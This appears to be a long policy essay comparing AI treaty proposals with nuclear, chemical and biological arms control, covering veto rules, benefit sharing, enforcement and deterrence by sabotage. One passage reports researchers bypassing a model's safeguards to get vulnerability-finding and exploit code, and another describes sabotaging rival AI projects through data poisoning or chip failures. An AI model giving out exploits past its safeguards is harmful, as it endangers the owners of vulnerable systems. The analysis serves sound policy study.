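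This argument assumes that states with a veto would accept an agreement on some terms. American delegates at the November talks looked for a text that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3, whereas diplomats accused the Russians of deliberate obstruction. A consensus rule provides no way to overcome a veto by a government that is content with no result. A state may also agree to a text and then violate it, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

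### Who could block an AI agreement

Few AI proposals specify how members would make decisions. OpenAI's 2023 post, the Norwegian-Finnish call and Amodei's suggestions to the Security Council all leave this open. The Global Call for AI Red Lines allows for negotiations in either the General Assembly or a smaller group of willing governments, but the choice largely determines who could block an agreement. In the September debate, Russia's deputy ambassador wanted any dialogue on AI to rest on consensus. The events in Geneva two months later gave supporters of an AI treaty good reason to resist that condition.

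| Route | Who could block an agreement | Who might be left out | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN forum with a consensus rule | Any participating state | Taiwan, which is not a UN member | CCW talks on autonomous weapons |
| UN General Assembly, by vote | No single state | Taiwan; any major power that refuses to join | Test-ban treaty, 1996 |
| Group of willing states | Depends on the rules they choose | The United States and China, unless they want to join | Landmine treaty, 1997 |
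| United States and China | Either of the two | Everyone else, at least at first | Early drafts of the NPT |

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, but Beijing would probably object to Taiwan taking part in any treaty that China joined. Inspectors who wanted to register chips as they left the factory would then need a separate arrangement with the government in Taipei.

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can study published research without Washington's consent, but inspectors would need it to enter an American data centre. November's committee vote of 79 to 57 on a much milder resolution also suggests that a majority for stronger measures would be hard to find.

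A small group of willing states can move faster, but it may end up with diluted rules if it hopes to attract a powerful outsider. The Council of Europe completed a binding convention on AI and human rights in 2024. The United States took part as an observer and wanted looser duties for companies. The final text lets each party decide how to apply the rules to the private sector, and it exempts national security.

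A coalition on AI might still have more influence over outsiders than the landmine campaign did. No group of countries controlled the supply of mines, whereas advanced chip factories depend on ASML, a Dutch company, and on suppliers in Japan and South Korea. But ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives the US government a say over their export, so a coalition could put much less pressure on the United States than on China.

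An agreement between the United States and China would bind the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, and each would have a veto. Other governments might reasonably resent being left out, but the agreement could later be opened to them. The NPT, for example, began with identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in 1967. Other states then negotiated changes, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. France and China did not join until 1992, which shows how long a major power can stay outside a treaty that others have negotiated.

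Choosing a narrower subject, such as Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, would not solve the problem of where to negotiate. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for such an agreement as "disconnected from reality". The BWC is the obvious forum, but governments would need the consent of the same members who have not finished one report after about 55 working days of talks.

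An AI treaty would also need a rule for lowering its training thresholds as methods improve. If every change required consensus, one member with a large AI industry could keep an outdated threshold in place for years, much as Russia has obstructed updates to the Wassenaar export lists. MIRI's draft agreement, one of the few attempts to deal with this problem, lets a technical body revise the thresholds.

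The CWC offers a tested procedure for updating its lists of chemicals without amending the treaty. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the Conference decides and can vote, so no single state can block the change.

Even this procedure may be too slow for AI. The lists did not include Novichok agents until June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, it would drop to about a twelfth in those 27 months. An AI body would need either a faster procedure or thresholds set from the start to fall automatically in line with the expected decline, so that members would have to agree to stop a reduction, not to approve each one.

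## Access to peaceful uses and the sharing of benefits

An AI treaty's limits on training would have little effect today on countries without a frontier developer, but could leave them dependent on a few foreign suppliers for decades. States that gave up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had a similar worry about access to civilian technology, and the treaty on each type of weapon contains a clause that addresses it.

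### Three clauses and the export controls that limit them

Article IV of the NPT recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" for every member that keeps to the treaty's ban on weapons. Members that can help others must do so, with particular regard for developing countries. But the article does not specify how much help they must give or which technologies the right covers. The hardest question is whether the right includes enriching uranium. Iran insists that it does, while the United States has usually denied it. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so the answer determines how close a state may come to a weapon without breaking the treaty.

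According to *BWC Article X* (Shearer et al., 2025), a group of Soviet-bloc states introduced what became Article X of the BWC in 1971, in wording largely taken from the NPT. Besides promising exchange, the article requires members to apply the convention without hampering one another's economic and technological development.

Article XI of the CWC is the most demanding. Members may not keep restrictions on one another that are incompatible with the convention and impede peaceful trade in chemicals. They must also review their own trade rules to make them consistent with the convention.

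| Clause | Who provides the help | What it leaves vague | Main dispute over exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article IV | IAEA and individual governments | Whether the right covers enrichment; how much help members owe | Conditions set by the Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| BWC, Article X | Individual governments; the convention has no organisation | What kind of help counts, and how much is enough | Denied sales of biological equipment; sanctions |
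| CWC, Article XI | OPCW and individual governments | Which trade restrictions are incompatible with the convention | Controls that exporters kept after the convention took effect |

Exporting governments settle many of these questions among themselves. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have, as a rule, refused to sell reactors or fuel to states outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless the buyer accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which has never joined the NPT. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons under the treaty could reasonably ask what they had gained by doing so, since India could now buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons.

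The Australia Group coordinates controls on chemicals, pathogens and related equipment. It first met in 1985, after Iraq had used imported chemicals to make weapons. In 1992 its members promised to review their controls, with the aim of removing them for states that complied with the CWC, but the controls remain. Some importing countries consider the controls a breach of the CWC's Article XI. The exporters answer that the treaties also forbid them to help anyone acquire the weapons, and that they can't comply without checking sales.

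The CWC handles one part of the problem better by tying trade to membership. Since 2000, it has barred members from trading chemicals on the second of its three lists with states that haven't joined. Joining therefore brings a government a specific benefit, whereas the general promises in the three clauses depend on what each exporter is willing to do.

### What diplomats think Article X requires

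Shearer and colleagues interviewed 48 people from 26 countries about Article X of the BWC between June 2024 and January 2025. Twenty-nine worked on or with national delegations, nine worked for international organisations and ten were independent experts. The researchers sorted the interviews by topic, using 67 codes, and counted how often each topic came up. They had invited 170 people and offices, and 13 delegations declined. The preprint therefore gives a good idea of the range of opinion but not of how many BWC members hold each view.

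Interviewees disagreed most about the article's purpose. Many from developing countries described a "grand bargain" in which states give up biological weapons in exchange for access to biology. Others, more often from richer countries, saw the BWC as a security treaty and wanted its aid to focus on the threat of deliberate attacks. The text supports both readings. It also sets no standard for compliance, so it can't settle disputes between donors who cite what they have given and recipients who cite what they still lack. *BWC Article X* notes that if compliance meant meeting every request, one unmet request would put every member in breach.

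Export controls were less divisive than the speeches in Geneva suggest. People from every region and income group broadly supported them. Some from non-aligned countries thought the controls made cooperation easier, because a supplier is more willing to sell to a laboratory whose precautions it trusts. The main complaint was secrecy. The Australia Group doesn't publish why its members refuse sales, so a rejected buyer can't contest the decision or correct whatever caused it.

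The effect of sanctions was harder to judge. Several interviewees cited figures showing very few licence refusals, and most sanctions exempt medical goods. But a company that fears trouble with Washington may never apply for a licence, and the lost sale would not appear in official figures. Refusals that affect only a small share of a rich country's exports could also block much of what one hospital or laboratory needs.

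The BWC's own tools for matching donors with recipients have worked poorly. Since the 2011 review conference, members have had a database for offers and requests. It held 30 offers and 76 requests when the researchers looked, and no interviewee could name a partnership it had produced. Countries are reluctant to advertise their weaknesses, and many don't know exactly what to ask for. They often go instead to the convention's support unit, which introduces them to a suitable donor. These introductions have reportedly led to some partnerships, but the unit has few staff.

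Members can also report on the help they give. Only 12 countries, the EU and one multinational partnership had done so. In August 2026, delegates discovered that the English request for these reports used the word "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every other year. The other five language versions meant every other year, according to CBW Events.

### The cooperation mechanism and its trust fund

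The BWC Working Group, which has to finish its report in December, is trying to create a body for this work. Under a compromise that Canada and the Philippines drafted in 2024, a 20-member steering group would run a cooperation programme and a trust fund, while an advisory group open to every member would oversee it and hear concerns about Article X. The support unit would get extra staff to help.

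The idea goes back to the protocol talks of the 1990s, when non-aligned states wanted a cooperation committee. The committee's proposed powers to prescribe new measures and assess each member's compliance were among the main obstacles to agreement. Most current proposals drop those powers and have the new body arrange help without ruling on whether anyone is obliged to provide it.

Negotiators have also weakened the funding. India reminded the group in August that the trust fund was originally going to receive assessed contributions, which every member must pay, but these became voluntary in the search for consensus. Donors can choose which projects their voluntary contributions support, and a government planning a five-year laboratory programme can't rely on them. Other organisations manage with a mixture of assessed and voluntary contributions, and one interviewee in the Johns Hopkins study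 described a voluntary fund where members felt so much pressure to contribute that payment was practically compulsory.

Countries still disagree about whether an importer can challenge a denied sale. Some want an independent body to rule on refusals, but exporters regard that as interference in decisions about their own security. Under India's and Norway's guidance, delegates agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions after rewording it to recall what earlier conferences had accepted, but they left one of its two sub-paragraphs open. If countries create the mechanism, it will offer poorer members more organised help, but probably no right to any particular technology.

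### Which AI proposals offer something in return

Some critics think AI nonproliferation proposals copy the restrictions of arms control but leave out the benefits offered in return. That is true of much existing policy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) traces a nonproliferation regime for AI chips to the American export controls of October 2022, which offered the excluded countries nothing in return for restraint.

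The "Secure Chips Agreement" proposed in the same paper goes a little further. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international AI agency had found to comply with its safeguards, so a state that accepted inspections would become eligible to buy them. This arrangement resembles the CWC's trade rule more than the aid clauses, and would be worth much more to a country that can afford a data centre than to one that can't.

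MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), aims to preserve access to existing AI applications while halting dangerous advances. This would protect what people already use, so it is less attractive to a country where few people use AI yet.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), written by a former OpenAI employee, makes the fullest offer. It would require the states likely to gain most from frontier AI to fund programmes for the others, especially in the Global South. Recipients could choose from subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training for local experts, and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to help write the agreement from the start, partly because many of them feel that the IAEA's aid has fallen short of its promises and partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. A state that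 broke the safety rules could lose its membership and, with it, access to frontier hardware and software.

His proposal gives recipients more say than any of the treaty clauses do, and would make the duty to contribute binding. But he leaves the amount and the method of funding open, and admits that nobody yet knows what a fair and attractive arrangement would look like. A rich member could therefore meet the obligation with a few training courses, as critics think some have done under Article X.

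Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager favour a nonproliferation regime as the foundation for AI governance over alternatives such as an international monopoly or the dominance of one power, according to Baylor University's *Dr. Richard Jordan Co-authors Article on AI Governance Regimes* (2024). Their "NPT+" would limit the spread of advanced AI, regulate its use and share its benefits. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), they start from the view that rules below the national level are not enough when people can profit from actions that harm society. Sharing benefits would also ease their concern about global inequality.

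Harry Law and Lewis Ho asked in a 2023 article whether the IAEA's dual mandate, to promote nuclear energy as well as inspect it, could be a model for AI. A dual mandate can attract political support, because a government with no reactors has little interest in safeguards but may support an agency that helps its hospitals treat cancer. It also creates a conflict of interest, since officials who promote a technology may hesitate to publicise its dangers. An AI agency could reduce that conflict by giving the two jobs separate staff and budgets.

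Later work has been more precise about what could be shared. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues distinguish between sharing AI resources such as computing power and data, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing part of the money made from AI.

Several of the best-known proposals therefore can't be faulted for leaving out benefit sharing. A better criticism is that their promises are as vague as those in the treaties, even though the record under Article X shows what happens when nobody defines how much help is enough.

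### How civilian aid helped India build a bomb

Sharing nuclear technology also carries risks. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave no inspector the right to check.

CIRUS had a thermal power of 40 megawatts. A reactor of this type makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for every megawatt-day of operation, so if it ran two-thirds of the time it would produce

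40 × 365 × 2/3 × 0.9 ≈ 8,800 grams a year

That is slightly more than the 8 kg the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. India built its own plant to extract the plutonium, using chemistry that the United States had made public in the 1950s. Many of India's scientists had trained in American laboratories. In May 1974 India exploded a device that it described as peaceful. The test did not violate the NPT, which India had not joined, but Canada considered it a betrayal of the two countries' agreement and ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

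Inspections might have deterred India from taking plutonium from CIRUS, but its engineers would still have kept what they had learned. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and argued that countries receiving such help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is more reassuring. It argues that a nuclear power programme gives a country useful skills but also makes secret weapons work easier to notice and gives foreign suppliers something to withdraw.

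The two findings are compatible. Aid can make a country more able to build a weapon and also give it more to lose if it tries. Which effect is stronger depends on what the supplier can still withhold after the aid has arrived.

### Sharing access without sharing the model

AI suppliers can withhold more than nuclear suppliers could. When people use a frontier model over the internet, the company keeps the weights in its own data centre, so a country can benefit from the model for years without possessing it. The company can also refuse certain requests, record suspicious ones, and close the account.

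The supplier can also offer the same model in more than one form. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is meant for selected organisations that defend computer systems.

| What a country receives | What it keeps if it leaves the agreement | How it could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
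| Money | Whatever it has already received | Paying for a forbidden project |
| Training for its experts | Their knowledge | Applying the skills to dangerous models |
| Use of a model over the internet | Past answers | Getting around safeguards; training a weaker model on the answers |
| Computing time in a foreign data centre | The results of past work | Hiding forbidden training among permitted jobs |
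| Chips | The chips, until they fail or become obsolete | Training a forbidden model at home |
| Model weights | The whole model | Removing safeguards, copying it, passing it on |

A country could put chips it receives for hospitals or schools to other uses. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 donated chips would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Sharing the weights of a trained model is riskier still because nobody can recall a copy.

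O'Keefe sees this danger. He warns that badly designed sharing could let a state break the agreement and keep the chips or weights, so the benefits have to be useful to recipients but hard to walk away with. A simple model shows why that is difficult. Let B be the value a country expects from future benefits, k the share it could keep after leaving, and r the chance that the supplier would otherwise have kept its promise. If the country would gain G by breaking the rules, it does better to stay when

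r × (1 − k) × B > G

Suppose B is 50 and G is 30. With reliable access over the internet, k is 0 and r is 1, so the country would lose 50 by leaving, which is more than G, and it stays. If it received chips that preserved 60 per cent of the value after it left, it would lose only 20 and might leave. It might also leave if it had only internet access and thought there was an even chance that the supplier would cut it off even if it stayed, because it would then lose only 25 on average by leaving.

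Access is therefore safer to share, but it gives the recipient a reason to stay only if the supplier is dependable. The IAEA has tried to address the same problem with nuclear fuel. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, from which a qualifying member can buy if its normal supply fails for political reasons. An AI agency could reserve computing capacity in several countries, but it would also need a model to run there, and whoever controlled that model could still withdraw it.

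### The suspension and selective release of Claude Mythos 5

Governments can cut off access to AI models quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality at once, so it switched both models off for everybody. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls.

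The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected that older and less capable models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but it also trained a new safety filter, and it reports that the filter blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

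On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), referred to a list of approved organisations and let their foreign employees use the model too. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that the list contained more than 100 American companies and institutions, in a story carried by CNA as *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. The government lifted the controls four days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos was available only to a set of American organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with officials.

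The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the law fits awkwardly because it was written for goods, software and technical information that cross borders. A frontier model's weights can stay in the United States while customers everywhere use the model.

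European officials complained about their new dependence on decisions in Washington. The argument over which allies could use the most cyber-capable models continued at NATO's July summit in Ankara, but only in informal conversations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*.

By September even access for safety testing had become selective. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic described as available only to a set of American organisations. Mint's *White House wants US government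 review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that an American official defended the policy by saying "they're American companies".

The government may have had good reasons for caution about a model that can find and exploit security flaws better than almost any human expert. A treaty might not have prevented the suspension, since exporters still decide on sales of biological equipment after five decades of Article X. But a treaty could require written reasons and a review by a fixed date. Buyers refused under the Australia Group's rules lack written reasons, and so did Anthropic in June, when it asked for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Foreign customers had even less recourse, because the order was addressed only to the company.

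Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, wants to share the results of safety tests even where governments won't share the models. He proposes a small UN unit that would evaluate frontier models under voluntary agreements like those AI companies have with the American and British institutes. This would give other countries independent information about systems that affect them, at much less risk than handing over chips or weights. The unit would still need American consent to test American models, and the US government has since asked the companies to withhold new models even from Britain.

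## What happens when a violation is found

A country that broke an AI agreement might lose access to foreign chips and models, but only after somebody discovered the breach and enough governments agreed that it had happened. AI proposals are often written as if detection led straight to a penalty. Wasil used the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia to show how treaty bodies respond to violations. Much has happened in all three since he wrote in November 2024, and in each case months or years passed between steps.

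### Iran and the lost inspections

IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, and spent years asking for an explanation. The agency's Board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The Board needed a second resolution to report the breach to the Security Council, and passed it only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

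The Board had reported Iran once before, in 2006. The Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused, as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Wasil credits the sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections. The procedure was the same this time, but the permanent members no longer agreed. Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto any measure in the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

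The air strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme but left the attackers knowing less about it. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, and Iran responded by keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived. In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

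Two agreements failed to get the inspectors back into those sites. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the deal void that November, according to the text of an IAEA report posted on the Iranian news site Tabnak. In June 2026 Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum to end their war and negotiate for 60 days. The memorandum committed them to agree on how to deal with the enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. President Trump claimed that this meant "100% inspection", which Iranian officials denied. IAEA head Rafael Grossi argued that the agency could not supervise without inspecting, according to JNS's *Grossi* (2026).

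The talks stalled. By November Iran was telling the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that since the 2025 strikes Iran had periodically let inspectors into undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but not into the bombed ones.

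Wasil's main lesson from Iran is that agreements depend on continued support from national leaders. The United States left the 2015 deal in 2018, although the IAEA kept reporting that Iran was within its limits. A state that accepts limits on AI in return for chips or market access would face the same risk of a new government elsewhere ending the deal.

### Syria and Russia

In March 2017 the Syrian air force attacked the village of Latamenah with sarin and chlorine. OPCW investigators found the air force responsible in 2020. In April 2021 OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The OPCW had never punished a member this way before.

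Part of the delay came from Russia, which supported the Syrian government. In November 2017 it vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW inquiry that had just blamed Syria for another sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun that April. In 2018, OPCW members gave the organization's own staff the power to assign blame. The United States had fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, more than six months before the inquiry reported.

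The suspension did not persuade President Assad to reveal the rest of his chemical weapons. They came to light only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024, much as Iraq's nuclear programme had come to light after its defeat in 1991. Experts who had worked for Assad then led inspectors to undeclared items, according to OPCW (2026). In March 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 further sites may have been involved (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). Syria regained its voting rights in July, while this work was still going on, because of what the OPCW called a "significant change in circumstances", according to DW.

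In Russia's case, members have evidence but have not agreed on guilt. Laboratories approved by the OPCW confirmed the tear gas CS in samples from a Ukrainian trench. Kyiv says a Russian drone attacked the trench in September 2024. The CWC forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, but the test cannot show who dropped it, and Russia denies responsibility. In November 2026, 34 countries and the EU called for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

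The diplomatic consequences for Russia have been small. It lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023 by a single vote and has failed to regain it every year since, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. It is still a member of the organisation. The OPCW may also struggle to pay for investigations. Members had not paid about a quarter of its 2026 budget, and the director-general asked staff to pause operational work from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

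### Challenge inspections and Article VI

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the CWC, as OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms. The treaty's formal investigation of alleged use has never been requested either. Members have instead asked for improvised missions, including to Syria, Britain, Germany and Malaysia. Britain invited OPCW experts in after the Salisbury poisoning, so they did not have to demand access to a suspect's laboratory. An AI agency might get its first cases in the same way, through an invitation from a country whose hospitals or power grid had been attacked by an AI system.

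On paper, challenge inspections are hard to block. Once a member requests one, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote against it within 12 hours. The 2015 Iran deal applied a similar rule to sanctions. If one of the other parties complained, the UN's earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and Russia and China could not veto the result, though they refused to recognise it.

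An AI treaty could copy this approach, for example by halting chip exports automatically unless members voted against doing so. But restoring sanctions did not get inspectors into Iran's bombed sites. States have probably avoided requesting challenge inspections because the accuser may have to reveal intelligence sources and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing.

Article VI of the BWC lets any member take a complaint to the Security Council. Russia first used it in October 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work on Ukrainian territory. A consultation among members the month before had ended without consensus. Russia wanted a commission to investigate and report by 30 November, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). Only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other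 ten members abstained, so it would have failed even without a veto.

Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that the Council's members did not find the evidence convincing. A stronger complaint would have faced difficulties too, because BWC members had never agreed on how such an investigation should work, as a UN official pointed out in The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*. The case also shows a drawback of automatic procedures. Under a rule like the CWC's, inspectors would probably have had to investigate Russia's claims. Under a similar rule for AI, a government could use repeated accusations to have a rival's laboratories searched.

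### Chip cut-offs, sanctions and withdrawal

Several AI proposals would punish a violator by cutting off its supply of chips, which a few suppliers could do without a UN vote. However, the chips a country already owns would keep working. A developer with 32,000 of them could finish the 90-day training run in the earlier example without buying more. A cut-off would hurt more over several years, as the country's chips became outdated, but it would also give the country a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

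Wider economic sanctions put pressure on a whole government, even one that no longer needs foreign chips. The Iranian case suggests that they can bring a state to negotiate, but nine years passed between the first referral and the 2015 deal. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and has continued to build nuclear weapons.

States could also respond by dropping their own restraint. If one side trained a forbidden model, the other would be free to do the same, so neither could expect to keep an advantage by cheating. This response needs no court or council. The United States used it against Russia under the INF missile treaty, publicly accusing Russia of a violation in 2014 and leaving the treaty in 2019. Russia kept the disputed missile, and both countries were then free to build more. For AI, the threat makes sense if governments mainly fear falling behind, but if they fear that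 nobody can control such a model, training a second one would add to the danger.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a treaty would hold without the threat of force, and argue that rivals can already threaten each other's AI projects. A government worried about a foreign project could spy on it, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. Since every major power could expect such attacks, none would risk trying to gain control through superintelligence. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

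Each government judges for itself whether a breach occurred, without needing a board or council to agree. That makes a response faster but a mistake more likely. To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves customers. They suggest that AI systems could carry out some of these inspections, reading secret code and reporting only whether a site complied.

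Covert sabotage is a doubtful deterrent, though. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps an attacker stay hidden. But a developer who doesn't recognize the sabotage has no reason to stop, and one who blames sabotage for an ordinary fault may retaliate against a country that did nothing.

*Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* also depends on each side being able to see and disrupt the other's projects, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes. Developers have good reason to improve their security, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if they became very good at resisting hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would be left, making the standoff dangerously unstable.

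A simple calculation shows how false alarms enter into this. Let q be the chance that a suspected project is real, D the damage a government would avoid by stopping a real one, and W the damage from attacking an innocent one. An attack seems worthwhile if

q > W ÷ (W + D)

If a mistaken attack would do as much damage as a rival's superintelligence, the government needs to be more than 50 per cent sure of a violation before it attacks. If it believes that the superintelligence would be nine times as bad, it needs to be only 10 per cent sure, and nine in ten attacks made at that level of confidence would hit a project that had broken no rule. Greater fear of superintelligence therefore makes a government's threat more credible, but it also means that the government might act on weaker evidence.

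In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed. UN inspectors had been back in the country for nearly four months, had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and wanted more time.

### Responding before a training run ends

The table shows how long four of the formal responses took.

| Case | Start | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
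| Syria | Attacks on Latamenah, March 2017 | Suspension of voting rights, April 2021 | Four years |
| Ukraine | Alleged tear-gas attack, September 2024 | Laboratory result announced, November 2026 | Two years and two months |
| Iran | IAEA finding, June 2025 | Referral to the Security Council, September 2026 | 15 months |
| Russia's BWC complaint | Letter to the Security Council, 24 October 2022 | Rejection, 2 November 2022 | Nine days |

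A developer could have completed five 90-day training runs in a row between the IAEA's finding on Iran and the referral to the Security Council. The Council can vote within days, but in the one case that moved quickly, it decided to take no action.

A challenge inspection would be quicker than most of these. Inspectors can arrive after 12 hours' notice, must get access within 108 hours of reaching the country, and then have 84 hours at the site. That adds up to eight and a half days, so they could catch even a 15-day run if somebody requested the inspection in its first six days. But their final report can take another 30 days, and members would still have to decide what to do.

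Negotiators could deal with this by agreeing on a temporary response in advance. The host might have to pause the disputed computers as soon as a request arrived and keep them idle until the inspectors left. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, pausing 200,000 chips for eight and a half days would cost about $82 million. If the alarm proved false, members could compensate the owner more easily than after an air strike. Chips that need approval from several parties to run could enforce a pause automatically, if they could be built. A pause would not help with a hidden data centre whose existence the host denied.

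### After somebody has copied the weights

Wasil does not expect states to comply with an AI agreement indefinitely. He hopes it would last long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced AI safely, which might mean decades with periods of tension. Weapons treaties can survive such periods partly because states can often repair the damage later. Iran could still dilute its uranium, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* reports that Syria destroyed 42 old munitions in August 2026. But a three-month lapse in an AI agreement could give a developer enough time to produce a forbidden model, and inspectors who watched the developer delete it could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

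Controlling chips would do little to prevent small-scale use of such a copy. The example model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each fragment of text. MIRI's draft treaty would allow groups of up to 16 advanced chips outside monitored facilities. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 chips could process

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 32,000 fragments a second

Real systems are slower, but even a small part of that would be plenty for a criminal group or a weapons laboratory. Serving millions of people or training a stronger successor would take far more chips, so governments could still make those uses difficult. They could also use the original model to look for software flaws that a thief might exploit, and get companies to fix them before an attack.
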